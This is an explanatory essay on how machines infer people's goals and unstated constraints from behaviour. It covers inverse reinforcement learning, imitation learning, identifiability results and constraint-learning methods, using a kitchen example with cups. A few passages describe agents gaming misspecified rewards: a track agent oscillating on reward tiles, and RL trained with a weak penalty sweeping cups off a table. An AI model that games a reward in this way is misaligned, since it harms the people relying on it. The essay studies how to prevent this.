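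Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a highway simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The method reproduced all five, including a "nasty" style in which the driver hit as many cars as possible. The learned reward weights mostly made sense. For example, collisions had a weight of −0.08 for the careful driver and +0.23 for the nasty one. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, and therefore crashed into them. The weight on collisions was slightly positive, at 0.009, although the crashes were only a side effect. Abbeel and Ng note that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

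For the same reason, a machine that matched the person's totals in the kitchen would also match her mistakes. If "tea on the floor" were a feature, the machine would spill about as much as she did. It could also match her on every feature it had and still break cups, if "broken cups" were not among them.

Learned reward functions can also depend on misleading cues. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which researchers trained reward functions on people's comparisons of pairs of recordings. The reward functions depended on the wrong cues even after many comparisons.

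### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many policies can produce the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng's method gives no reason to prefer one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the probability distribution over trajectories (whole sequences of states and actions) that matches the totals and is otherwise as evenly spread as possible. When actions have predictable results, this distribution has a simple form:

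P(trajectory) ∝ exp(total reward)

This applies noisy rationality to whole trajectories instead of single actions, which changes the probabilities. If three routes are equally good but two share their first step, choosing action by action gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while choosing among whole trajectories gives each route a third.

The learner begins with arbitrary weights and adjusts each one in proportion to a difference:

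observed feature total − expected feature total under the current weights

Suppose the only options in the kitchen are to sweep the four cups onto the floor, which breaks them, stack them where they are, or carry them to the sink. The features are the number of broken cups and the number of cups in the sink. With both weights at zero, each plan has a probability of one third, so the expected totals are 1.33 broken cups and 1.33 cups in the sink. The observed totals are 0 and 4. If each weight moves by a tenth of the difference between the observed and expected totals, the weight on broken cups becomes −0.13 and the weight on cups in the sink becomes +0.27. The probability of carrying rises from 33% to 65%, and the probability of sweeping falls to 13%. Further updates go in the same direction and get smaller as the expected totals approach the observed ones.

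If seconds spent were a third feature, the first update would give them a positive weight too, because she took 60 seconds and the three plans average 24. That weight would imply that she likes taking longer. Adding a slower way of carrying cups to the options could correct this, because her choice of the faster way would then be evidence that she prefers to save time. Like inverse planning, IRL depends on which alternatives the model includes.

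Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described roads by 22 features, such as speed, number of lanes and types of turn. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver traveled, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action version and 72.4% for the fastest route. Learning the drivers' preferences therefore improved the predictions, but the choice between the two forms of noisy rationality made little difference.

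### Imperfect demonstrations

Copying people's behavior can also help a machine recognize their goals, because their habits are informative. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who always walks to the grocery store through a park to the north, although an eastward route takes just as long. When this person sets off east, they are probably going to work. An observer who assumes only that people take short routes can't tell whether they are going to work or to the store.

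GRAIL learns a separate policy for each candidate goal from demonstrations of people or agents pursuing that goal. Given part of a new path, it checks how closely each policy's actions match the observed ones and chooses the goal whose policy matches best. One version learns the policies by behavioral cloning. Another uses adversarial imitation, which trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behavior from the demonstrations. A third also learns a reward function, but uses only the resulting policy to recognize goals.

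The researchers tested GRAIL in a small grid world against a method that uses RL to learn how to reach each goal. In their version of the park example, there were two goals and the agent had a preferred route to each. After seeing 20 to 40% of the path, GRAIL identified the goal perfectly, while the RL method had an F1 score between about 0.3 and 0.5 (1 is perfect), no better than chance. They also made an agent turn around needlessly before each move. The table shows F1 scores after 30% of the path.

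| Demonstrations | Goals | RL method | GRAIL, cloning | GRAIL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless turns | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Needless turns | 4 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Needless turns | 6 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Shortest paths | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Shortest paths | 4 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Shortest paths | 6 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

GRAIL's advantage is greatest when the agent behaves oddly in a consistent way and there are more goals to distinguish. When the agent took shortest paths, the RL method did best with two or four goals. Each grid goal had only seven training demonstrations and three test paths, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. On a simulated robot arm with four goals, the cloning version did best when the researchers added random noise to the actions. The paper is inconsistent about clean demonstrations on the arm. Its introduction reports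 that GRAIL matched or slightly trailed the RL method, but its results section reports that GRAIL beat it.

GRAIL still chooses from a fixed list of goals, and someone has to sort the training demonstrations by goal. For recordings of real people, this would require human labels. The odd behavior was also artificial. A machine could learn from such data that one person always carries cups the long way around the table, but not whether she likes the view or is avoiding a loose floorboard.

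### Learning from video without actions

Behavioral cloning needs a record of actions, which ordinary video lacks. One solution is to track the positions of people's bodies and train an agent to reproduce them. Another is to infer the missing actions, as Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) did for the video game Minecraft in OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)*.

They paid people to play while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. They then used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse-dynamics model, a network that infers which action happened at each moment of a video. The model uses later frames as well as earlier ones, which makes the task much easier. For example, if a menu is open in the next frame, the player probably just pressed the key that opens it. The model identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly, and later tests suggested that about 100 hours of recordings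 would have been enough.

The researchers then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web, filtered it to about 70,000, and used the model to fill in the actions. They trained a policy on this data by behavioral cloning. The policy could see only past frames, as it would when playing. It learned to chop down trees, make planks, swim, hunt animals, and build a pillar under itself by jumping and placing blocks. But it built only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. The researchers had no way to give the policy a particular task, so they could not use whatever it had learned about players' goals to direct it.

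The policy received no text, but the researchers used language to choose its training data. They found the videos with search terms such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and trained the filter on images people had labeled. In a side experiment, they also trained on captions, which made the policy weakly steerable.

A model that imitates Minecraft players uses the same keyboard and mouse controls as they do, but a robot doesn't have the same hands as the person it imitates. By 2026 developers had far more video, but this difficulty remained. Liber-0's training data included about 30 times as many hours of human activity as VPT's filtered set, and LiberAI still added glove recordings of hand movements.

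### Human means as well as human ends

Imitating people may itself give some protection against fulfilling a goal too literally. People clear tables in ways that already respect most of what they care about. A machine trained to imitate a hundred thousand demonstrations of people carrying cups assigns nearly all its probability to carrying them, so it keeps the cups whole even if nothing inside it represents breakage as bad. Unlike the Outcome Pump, it doesn't search every possible future for one that meets the goal, so it picks up people's methods as well as their goals.

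It could do all this without representing why people carry cups, though it might represent some of the reasons. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues note that a cloned policy has to infer a player's intent from past frames to predict what comes next. A model that inferred whether the person was heading for the sink or the bookshelf would better predict what she does next. It would gain less from representing her wish not to break the cups, because she carries them carefully in almost every recording.

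The argument works best in familiar situations, since it assumes that the same movements will have the same effects. If a robot's arm is longer than the person's, copying her reach will knock over the vase, and if the cups are paper, copying her grip will crush them. She would adjust at once because she knows what the grip is for, but the robot has to rely on whatever similar cases its data contains. Its errors can also compound until it reaches situations no person has been in, where it has no human method to copy.

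The methods people use to reach their goals are also not always good. The highway learner copied the nasty driver as faithfully as the careful one, and a machine trained on videos of people throwing crockery would learn to throw it too.

### Going beyond the demonstrations

An agent trained only to copy people is unlikely to do better than they do, so developers often add reinforcement learning (RL). Baker, Akkaya and colleagues rewarded their agent for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, a tool that takes skilled players more than 20 minutes to make. An agent trained from scratch got almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably, though it sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves. The best agent started from the cloned policy, trained further on videos of the early game, and then played about 1.3 million games with rewards. The table compares it with human players who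 had the same goal and ten-minute limit.

| Item | Agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamonds | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

During RL, the researchers penalized the agent for moving away from the cloned policy. They did this to stop it from forgetting skills it would need later, and without the penalty it never got past the first few items. In principle, such a penalty also preserves human means. If training maximizes reward minus λ times a standard measure of the distance from the copy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the ideal result is:

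P(trajectory) ∝ P_copy(trajectory) × exp(total reward / λ)

Suppose the copier sweeps the cups off the table once for every 100,000 times it carries them, and the reward covers only the empty table and the time taken, so that sweeping earns 98 points and carrying earns 40, as before. If these are the only two options, the trained machine will sweep 0.3% of the time when λ is 10, 52% when λ is 5, and 95% when λ is 4. It will keep carrying the cups as people do only while the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the extra reward for sweeping. Developers who want better-than-human performance have a reason to weaken that penalty.

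A better reward function would make the habit less important. If the reward function also penalized broken cups, RL would make sweeping even rarer than it was in the copy. But it would still favor stacking the cups on the floor, so with a small enough λ the machine would learn to do that instead.

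## Why behavior alone does not determine a person's goals

More than one reward function always fits a person's behavior, even if she plans perfectly and a machine knows what she would do in every situation. Some of this ambiguity is harmless because the same actions are best under all of these reward functions, but some of it could lead the machine to work against her.

### A perfectly rational person

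Suppose the woman carrying cups to the sink always chooses the best plan for her reward function. If someone doubled all her rewards, she would make the same choices. Adding a constant to the reward for every step also changes nothing, as long as all her plans last equally long. (If the task ends when the last cup is in the sink, a bonus for every step gives her a reason to dawdle.)

Potential shaping is a less obvious change. It assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adjusts the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

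R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount rate, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, 10 points one step from now are worth 9 points now.

Suppose she gets 25 points for putting a cup in the sink, and that holding a cup has a potential of 10 while every other state has a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, shaping gives her 9 points for picking up the cup and 15 for putting it in the sink. Starting with the cup on the table, this plan is worth 9 + 0.9 × 15, or 22.5, the same as 0.9 × 25 without shaping. Picking the cup up and putting it back earns 9 points and then loses 10, which cancel out after discounting. In general, shaping changes the value of every plan by the same amount, so an observer can't tell whether she enjoys holding cups, but a machine can help her in that kitchen without this information.

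*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that only three kinds of change to a reward function leave its ranking of all policies intact: potential shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. As an example of the third, suppose one cup in 100 chips when a person puts it in the sink. A reward of 1 point for every cup then has the same average as a reward of 100 points for a chipped cup and nothing for a whole one, so the difference is harmless in that kitchen. In a kitchen with a rougher sink, where one cup in ten chips, the second reward would average 10 points per cup while the first would still average 1. Ambiguity that is harmless in one place can therefore matter when a machine applies what it has learned there to another.

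A perfect planner's behavior also doesn't reveal how she ranks the plans she rejects. Under the earlier scoring of 25 points per cup in the sink, carrying the cups scores 40 points and stacking them on the floor scores −10. Sweeping scores −202 with the penalty for broken cups and −2 without it. Carrying scores highest either way, so she carries the cups whether or not she minds broken ones.

Watching her in another situation could settle this. If she had to clear the table while the way to the sink was blocked, she would stack the dishes if she cared about breaking them and sweep them if she didn't. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity. Her mistakes would also help, since under noisy rationality, how often she makes each one shows how she ranks the plans she usually avoids. But the observer can use her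 mistakes this way only if it already knows how she makes them.

### Any goal fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about a person's goals without knowing how she plans. They assume the observer has her whole policy π and a complete account of how the world responds to her actions, which is more than any video could provide. The observer can then predict everything she will do, but must still split the policy into a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

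Any reward function is compatible with a person's policy π, because some planner produces π no matter what reward function it receives. Watching a perfectly rational person in enough environments removes the ambiguity about breakage, but when the planner is unknown, more observation cannot help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

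Such a planner is an absurd theory of a person, and the usual way to get rid of absurd theories is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work. They construct three pairs that fit any policy:

- An indifferent planner with zero reward. The planner p_π returns π for every reward function, so p_π(0) = π. On this account the woman wants nothing and simply moves the way she does.
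- A greedy planner with a reward for whatever she did. The reward R_π(s, a) is 1 if a is the action she takes in state s, and 0 otherwise. The greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which is always her own action, so p_g(R_π) = π. She wants every movement she makes, including dripping the tea and leaving the fifth cup behind the vase.
- The greedy pair with both signs reversed. The reverse of a planner is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π. She hates every movement she makes and always picks the worst one available.

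Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Applying the planner to the reward function gives back the policy π, so any pair that fits contains all the information in π, and its shortest program can't be much shorter than the one for π alone. The three pairs above need only that program and a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

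The length of a program depends on the programming language. In a specially designed language, one symbol could stand for the woman's true planner and reward function, while the absurd pairs could take millions. The theorem therefore assumes a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing both signs add at most a small number of symbols, c. The three pairs are then within c symbols of the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Still, the assumption seems mild, and choosing a language to favor the true pair would require already knowing that pair.

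They argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is considerably longer than the absurd ones because it would have to specify the size of every human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, a difference the true pair would have to include. People also disagree across cultures about which choices are mistakes, and sometimes they disagree with their own earlier answers, so the right split seems to contain information that the policy does not.

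Even if this argument were wrong, choosing the simplest explanation would not identify a person's goals. Reversing the signs of both her true goals and her true way of planning gives another explanation that fits her behavior equally well and is at most slightly longer. Occam's razor therefore can't distinguish a woman who wants whole cups and plans sensibly from one who wants broken cups but plans against her own goal.

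Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the indifferent pair about as simple as before. Penalizing only complicated reward functions favors zero reward, and penalizing only complicated planners favors the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow a mixture that treats her as indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

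The possible cost to her is large. The regret of a policy is the best total reward anyone could have earned minus the total it earns. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from Everitt and colleagues, which holds for any policy π the machine might follow:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Under some reward function that the observer can't rule out, the machine's policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible one. This is because −R is a candidate whenever R is. A policy's regrets under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, so one of them must be at least half the gap. In the kitchen, with the penalty for breakage, carrying earns 40 points and sweeping earns −202, a gap of 242. A machine that stacks the cups on the floor has a regret of 50 under that reward function and 192 under its negative.

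### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

An IRL system therefore has to assume something about how people plan. Skalse and Abate (2023) work out how far a person may depart from three common assumptions before the inferred reward function goes wrong. The assumptions are optimality, noisy rationality, and maximum causal entropy, which assumes that a person maximizes their reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The table shows which departures each assumption tolerates, depending on whether the system has to identify only the person's best policies or rank all policies.

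| Assumed planner | To find her best policies | To rank all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | No error | Impossible even without error |
| Noisy rationality | Any error that leaves the best actions the most likely ones in every state | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some errors, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

Noisy rationality is the safest of the three. The machine will find the woman's best policies even if she is much clumsier than it assumes and makes some mistakes more often than others. But it goes wrong if, in some situations, she usually does something other than what is best by her own standards.

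All of this assumes that the machine has the right discount rate and the right account of what actions do. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that small errors in either can have large effects. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of policies, 1 means the opposite ranking, and about 0.5 means the two are unrelated. However small the error, none of the three assumptions can guarantee a distance below 0.5. Published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so some error is practically certain.

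The clearest example uses a slippery floor. Someone who tries to step right moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose she loses 1 point for moving straight right and gains 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed on the left. Trying to step right earns her 1 point on average, so she keeps doing it. A machine that assumes the floor is dry will infer that she likes moving straight right. If it then helps her on a dry floor, it will move her straight right, which loses 1 point per step, when moving straight left would gain 1.

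That error isn't small, because a floor can't be both slippery and dry. On a floor where 1% of steps go astray, the diagonal moves would have to be worth 199 points to produce the same reversal. The theorem allows such extreme preferences, which is how a tiny error can have an enormous effect, but few people have them. Skalse and Abate point out that theirs is a worst-case analysis, and that ruling out strange reward functions in advance might restore some guarantees, provided the true one isn't among those ruled out. According to them, Chan and colleagues tested IRL with several models of human bias from psychology and found that wrong models could cause large errors, but that the errors shrank as the models improved. The theorems are a good reason to check an inferred reward function before relying on it, but they don't show that it will usually be badly wrong.

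### Options the person didn't have

The machine can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

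In one study, simulated people chose routes across a grid with patches of lava. Each person chose the best route on her own list of options, and a robot inferred her preferences from that choice using a different list. In the worst cases, her list lacked the best route overall and included routes missing from the robot's list. For example, she might choose the better of two poor routes when every alternative on the robot's list was shorter and touched less lava. The robot would then infer that she preferred long routes through lava.

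Freedman and colleagues measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew her real options. The average loss was 2.06 in that group. It was 0.23 when the robot's list included all her options plus a better one she lacked, and about zero when both lists contained the best route but otherwise overlapped only partly. The median loss was zero in every group, so most wrong lists did no damage, but a few caused large losses. A single case with a loss of 24.7 accounts for about half of the 2.06 average.

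The researchers suggest giving the robot a list that is too long rather than too short. A longer list is more likely to include revealing alternatives such as the sweep, but it can also mislead, as in the peanuts example. If the woman has forgotten about a tray in the cupboard, a machine that counts it among her options will infer that she likes making four trips, because it cannot tell from the video what she remembers.

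### Temptation

Many human mistakes are habits rather than random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict each cigarette correctly and still be wrong about what this person values. Noisy rationality can't explain the smoking as an error, because it assumes that a person's most likely action is the one they value most.

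One model of human choice allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward d steps away is divided by 1 + kd, where a higher k means a more impatient person. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). On day 30, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 only 55, so the person now prefers the $100.

Someone like this might set out for a vegetarian cafe, pass a donut store on the way, and go in. Someone who knows their own weakness might take a longer route that avoids the store. The model allows for both kinds of person, along with people who don't discount this way and people with false beliefs, and infers preferences, beliefs and biases together.

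In one test, the model's data showed the same person eating at the donut store twice and at the cafe once. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe, which is only a little better than even and seems right for three meals. A version without the bias inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. Human judges reasoned similarly to the model with the bias. The 120 participants found giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, the most plausible of several explanations for the detours, although they had already seen the person go to the cafe twice.

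The researchers wrote this bias into the model by hand, and in doing so they also decided which of the person's conflicting choices reflected their real preference. The model treats what the person wants from a distance as the preference and the donut as a lapse. The same three meals also fit the view that the person really wants the donut and never meant to keep a resolution to eat at the cafe.

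### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann call judgments like this normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a person's goal or mistake, and observation alone can't supply them. Their theorem applies to human observers too, yet people often agree about what someone else is trying to do and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn by observing. If some of these are innate, infants should show them before they can speak.

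A few assumptions may be enough to infer a person's goals from behavior. For example, assuming that people usually choose what is better for them over what is worse rules out the explanation that the woman wants broken cups and always fails to break them. Stuart Russell, who helped found IRL, used a similar example to question how much the theorem matters in practice. He pointed to Garry Kasparov, who won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. It would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov was trying to lose and failed.

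Armstrong agreed about Kasparov but replied that he had played chess against his young daughter, tried to lose to encourage her, and sometimes failed. A bad move can be either a mistake or a deliberate kindness. To tell which, an observer has to know what a $700,000 prize means to an adult and why the same sum in Monopoly money means something else, because both look like colored paper on video.

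Armstrong thinks language models have largely overcome this difficulty, because their training text is full of people's explanations of one another's behavior. He described a weak queen move by Kasparov to GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. With Deep Blue as the opponent, GPT-3 answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win, but with his young daughter as the opponent, it answered that he probably cared more about encouraging her. A few prompts are weak evidence, but the argument doesn't depend on GPT-3. It does require, as Armstrong notes, that a model's words refer to the right things in the world, since a good account of human flourishing is no use to a machine that misidentifies flourishing.

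A system without text must get its assumptions from another source. Engineers can build them in, as they do when they choose noisy rationality, which excludes the absurd pairs but misreads the smoker. They could also have the system learn the planner from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this on simple simulated problems and found that it might work if training keeps the learned planner close to optimal. That requirement is itself a normative assumption, though a weaker one than a complete model of human bias.

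Another way to learn the planner is to observe people doing tasks whose goals are already known, then apply the learned planner to other tasks. But someone would have to label the recordings with those goals. Pooling unlabeled recordings of many people doesn't solve the problem, because the greedy planner fits all of them, with a different reward function for each person.

Some decisions reveal more about a person's goals than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyzes yes-or-no choices under uncertainty, in which a person has to trade off two kinds of error. Someone sniffing an old carton of milk, for instance, risks either throwing out good milk or drinking bad milk. The paper proves that an observer can identify the exact trade-off even if the person decides imperfectly, and that greater uncertainty makes this easier. However, the observer has only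 one trade-off to identify, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem must still assume something about how the person's choices relate to that trade-off.

The same action can serve different goals, and seeing the person's reasoning would help tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. A camera records only the call. Even with a record of her brain activity, someone would have to work out which parts represented the cards and which represented Bob.

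A camera does record how people react afterward. If the woman spills tea, she may wince and fetch a cloth. A system that assumes people try to undo what they didn't intend could learn from ordinary, unlabeled video that the spill was a mistake. The assumption would sometimes mislead the system, since she also takes the cups out of the sink the next morning, although she meant to put them there. It also wouldn't help with cups that never break, because there would be no reaction to a break to observe.

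## Inferring the constraints people leave unstated

When a machine fulfills a goal too literally, it usually violates a constraint nobody stated. The Outcome Pump's goal omitted keeping the mother alive, and the goal "table empty" omitted keeping the cups intact. A machine that learned such constraints by watching people could pursue a carelessly worded goal without doing much harm.

Respecting a constraint sometimes takes extra time or effort, which a camera can record. If someone takes a longer route than the goal alone requires, an unstated constraint may explain the extra steps.

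### A vase in the way

Suppose a woman crosses a room to reach a door. The straight route takes 4 steps and knocks over a vase, and the way around takes 6. An observer assumes that she either doesn't care about the vase or would find breaking it as bad as walking 5 extra steps. The observer assigns a prior probability of 0.1 to her caring and assumes that she is noisily rational, with β = 1.

If she is indifferent, she goes around with probability e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 0.12. If she cares, the straight route is as undesirable to her as a 9-step route, so she goes around with probability 0.95. By Bayes' rule, seeing one detour raises the probability that she cares from 0.1 to 0.47, and seeing a second raises it to 0.88.

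If the vase stands in a corner, away from both routes, the two hypotheses predict the same walk, so the probability that she cares stays at 0.1 however often she crosses the room. If the vase is in the way but going around it takes no extra steps, one detour raises the probability only to 0.18. People's behavior therefore reveals a constraint only when one of the options they were choosing between would have broken it, and the evidence is weak unless that option would have saved them something.

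Her detours are also weak evidence of how much she cares. With a penalty of 5, she already goes around 95% of the time, and with a penalty of 50 she would do so almost every time. Many more observations would help, but slowly. If she never breaks the vase in N crossings, the penalty is probably at least about 2 + ln N steps, which is 9 for a thousand crossings and 16 for a million. A machine that inferred a penalty of 16 would still break the vase to save 20 steps.

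### Searching for the missing constraint

In the vase example, the observer already suspects that the vase matters. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) describes a program that looks for constraints itself. It takes a model of the environment, a simple reward function such as "reach the goal by a short path", and recorded paths. The constraints it infers can forbid a location, an action, or a feature of the situation.

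The method builds on maximum-entropy IRL but gives forbidden paths a probability of zero, which makes the remaining ones more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most predicted behavior without ruling out anything a person actually did. The method adds one constraint at a time and stops when the next one would barely improve the predictions.

Suppose the room also has a longer, 8-step route around the vase, and every recorded walk takes the 6-step route. With no constraints, the model gives the 6-step route a probability of 0.12. Forbidding the vase's location raises this to 0.88, and also forbidding the longer route raises it to 1. The second constraint is false, since she wouldn't object to the longer route, but it makes the predictions fit better. The improvement is 0.13 by Scobee and Sastry's measure, just above their threshold of 0.1, so their program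 would accept the constraint. More recordings would help, because if the model is right, there is a 92% chance that at least one of twenty walks would take the longer route and so rule out the false constraint.

The constraints that best fit the observed behavior would forbid everything people didn't do. Scobee and Sastry point this out and limit it by adding constraints one at a time, up to a threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another option, which is to subtract a penalty for the number of constraints. Someone still has to choose the threshold or the size of the penalty.

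They tested the program on 100 simulated paths across a 9-by-9 grid. It found constraints of all three kinds, but missed a rule against moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so few paths would have gone that way even without the rule. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The program correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three free squares as forbidden.

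### Learning constraints with neural networks

Checking every location and action one by one is impractical for a robot with many joints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) trains a neural network to score each combination of state and action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). The method first trains an agent to maximize the known reward while avoiding whatever the network forbids. It then adjusts the network to raise the scores of the expert's actions and lower those of the agent's. If the agent has found a high-reward shortcut that the expert never took, the network learns to forbid it. The two steps repeat, and an extra training term pushes all scores toward 1 so that the network forbids as little as possible.

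One test is a simple case of literal fulfillment. The designer wants an agent to go around a track, and the agent gets 3 points whenever it moves onto certain tiles. An agent trained only on the points stepped back and forth on one tile and outscored the expert, who did laps. With the learned constraints, the agent behaved as well as the expert. The demonstrations were informative because the expert kept going at every one of those tiles when it could have stepped back and forth for more points.

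Anwar and colleagues also took a constraint learned from a simulated four-legged robot, which had to stay out of an area behind its starting point, and applied it to two other robots. One had two disabled legs, and the other had a different body and a different task. Both did as well as an expert. Constraints learned by two simpler methods also prevented violations, but they were so restrictive that the robots earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraint.

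### Constraints shared across tasks

A person who carries cups, makes toast and waters plants wants the plates to stay intact throughout. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) introduced the problem of learning a constraint that several tasks share. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use demonstrations of different tasks to avoid learning constraints that forbid too much. If the person never goes near the window while making toast, a machine might infer that the window is off limits, but seeing her water plants there would show that it isn't.

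The method needs demonstrations and a reward function for each task. It trains one agent per task, all under the same constraint. After each round, it picks the constraint that best separates the agents' behavior from the experts'.

The researchers tested this in a simulated maze with ten tasks, where the learner had to work out where the walls were from the experts' paths. A network trained on a single task predicted nonexistent walls that would have made more than half the tasks impossible. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs also failed, but one network trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the maze.

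Different tasks help because each one tests different constraints. But as Kim and colleagues note, if two possible constraints differ only in states that no expert visits, there is no clear way to choose between them from the data. They prove that a learner could identify the constraint completely, but only from as many distinct optimal experts as there are combinations of state and action, each of them restricted by the constraint. For Scobee and Sastry's grid, with 81 squares and eight moves, that would mean 648 experts. More practically, they also prove that after enough tasks, the learner will on average be about as safe as the experts on new tasks of the same kind, though this doesn't rule out a rare disaster.

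All these methods start from a known reward function, whereas a machine that learns from video would usually have to infer the goal as well. If it infers the wrong goal, it can also infer a false constraint. For example, if it infers that a woman walking to the window is heading for the sink, it will search for something between her and the sink that she must be avoiding.

Earlier methods for inferring constraints often need an agent to try unsafe behavior, or recordings of it. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations. The program learns from these how the world responds to actions, then simulates small changes to each demonstration that would have earned more reward. Since the expert passed up these improvements, the program treats them as probably forbidden. The researchers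 report safer behavior from less data than existing methods that learn from fixed recordings. However, the simulated changes stay close to what the expert did. They might include carrying a cup lower or faster, but probably not sweeping four cups off a table.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) addresses untested constraints with a program that chooses where the next demonstration should start and end so that the path will reduce the program's uncertainty. In the vase example, it could choose two points on either side of the vase for the woman to walk between. This isn't possible when the program has only recorded video.

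### An unbroken vase in a lived-in room

A machine can sometimes find evidence of choices it didn't observe. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a vase is still intact in the middle of a busy room, the people who live there have probably been walking around it.

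Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), looks for the reward function that makes the present state of the room most probable:

P(room | reward) = ∑ P(history | reward)

The sum covers every history that would leave the room as it is now. In the vase example, suppose the machine starts with only the information that the woman has crossed the room three times and that nobody has replaced the vase. If she is indifferent, the chance of finding the vase whole is 0.12³, or 0.2%. If she cares, it is 0.95³, or 86%. The unbroken vase therefore raises the probability that she cares from 0.1 to 0.98, the same as if the machine had observed all three detours.

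The researchers tested RLSP in small grid worlds where a simulated person, Alice, had been acting before a robot arrived. The robot received an incomplete goal, such as going to a purple door, and combined it with the reward function it inferred from the room. They compared this robot with one that followed only the stated goal and two that also avoided side effects. One was penalized for any difference from the room's initial state. The other was penalized for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing, so it would avoid breaking a vase because nobody can unbreak it.

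| Test | Stated goal only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Fragile toy train moving on a track | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no stated goal | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, as the goal states | Succeeds | Partly succeeds | Partly succeeds | Succeeds |
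| Train needs a battery, but the goal omits this | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

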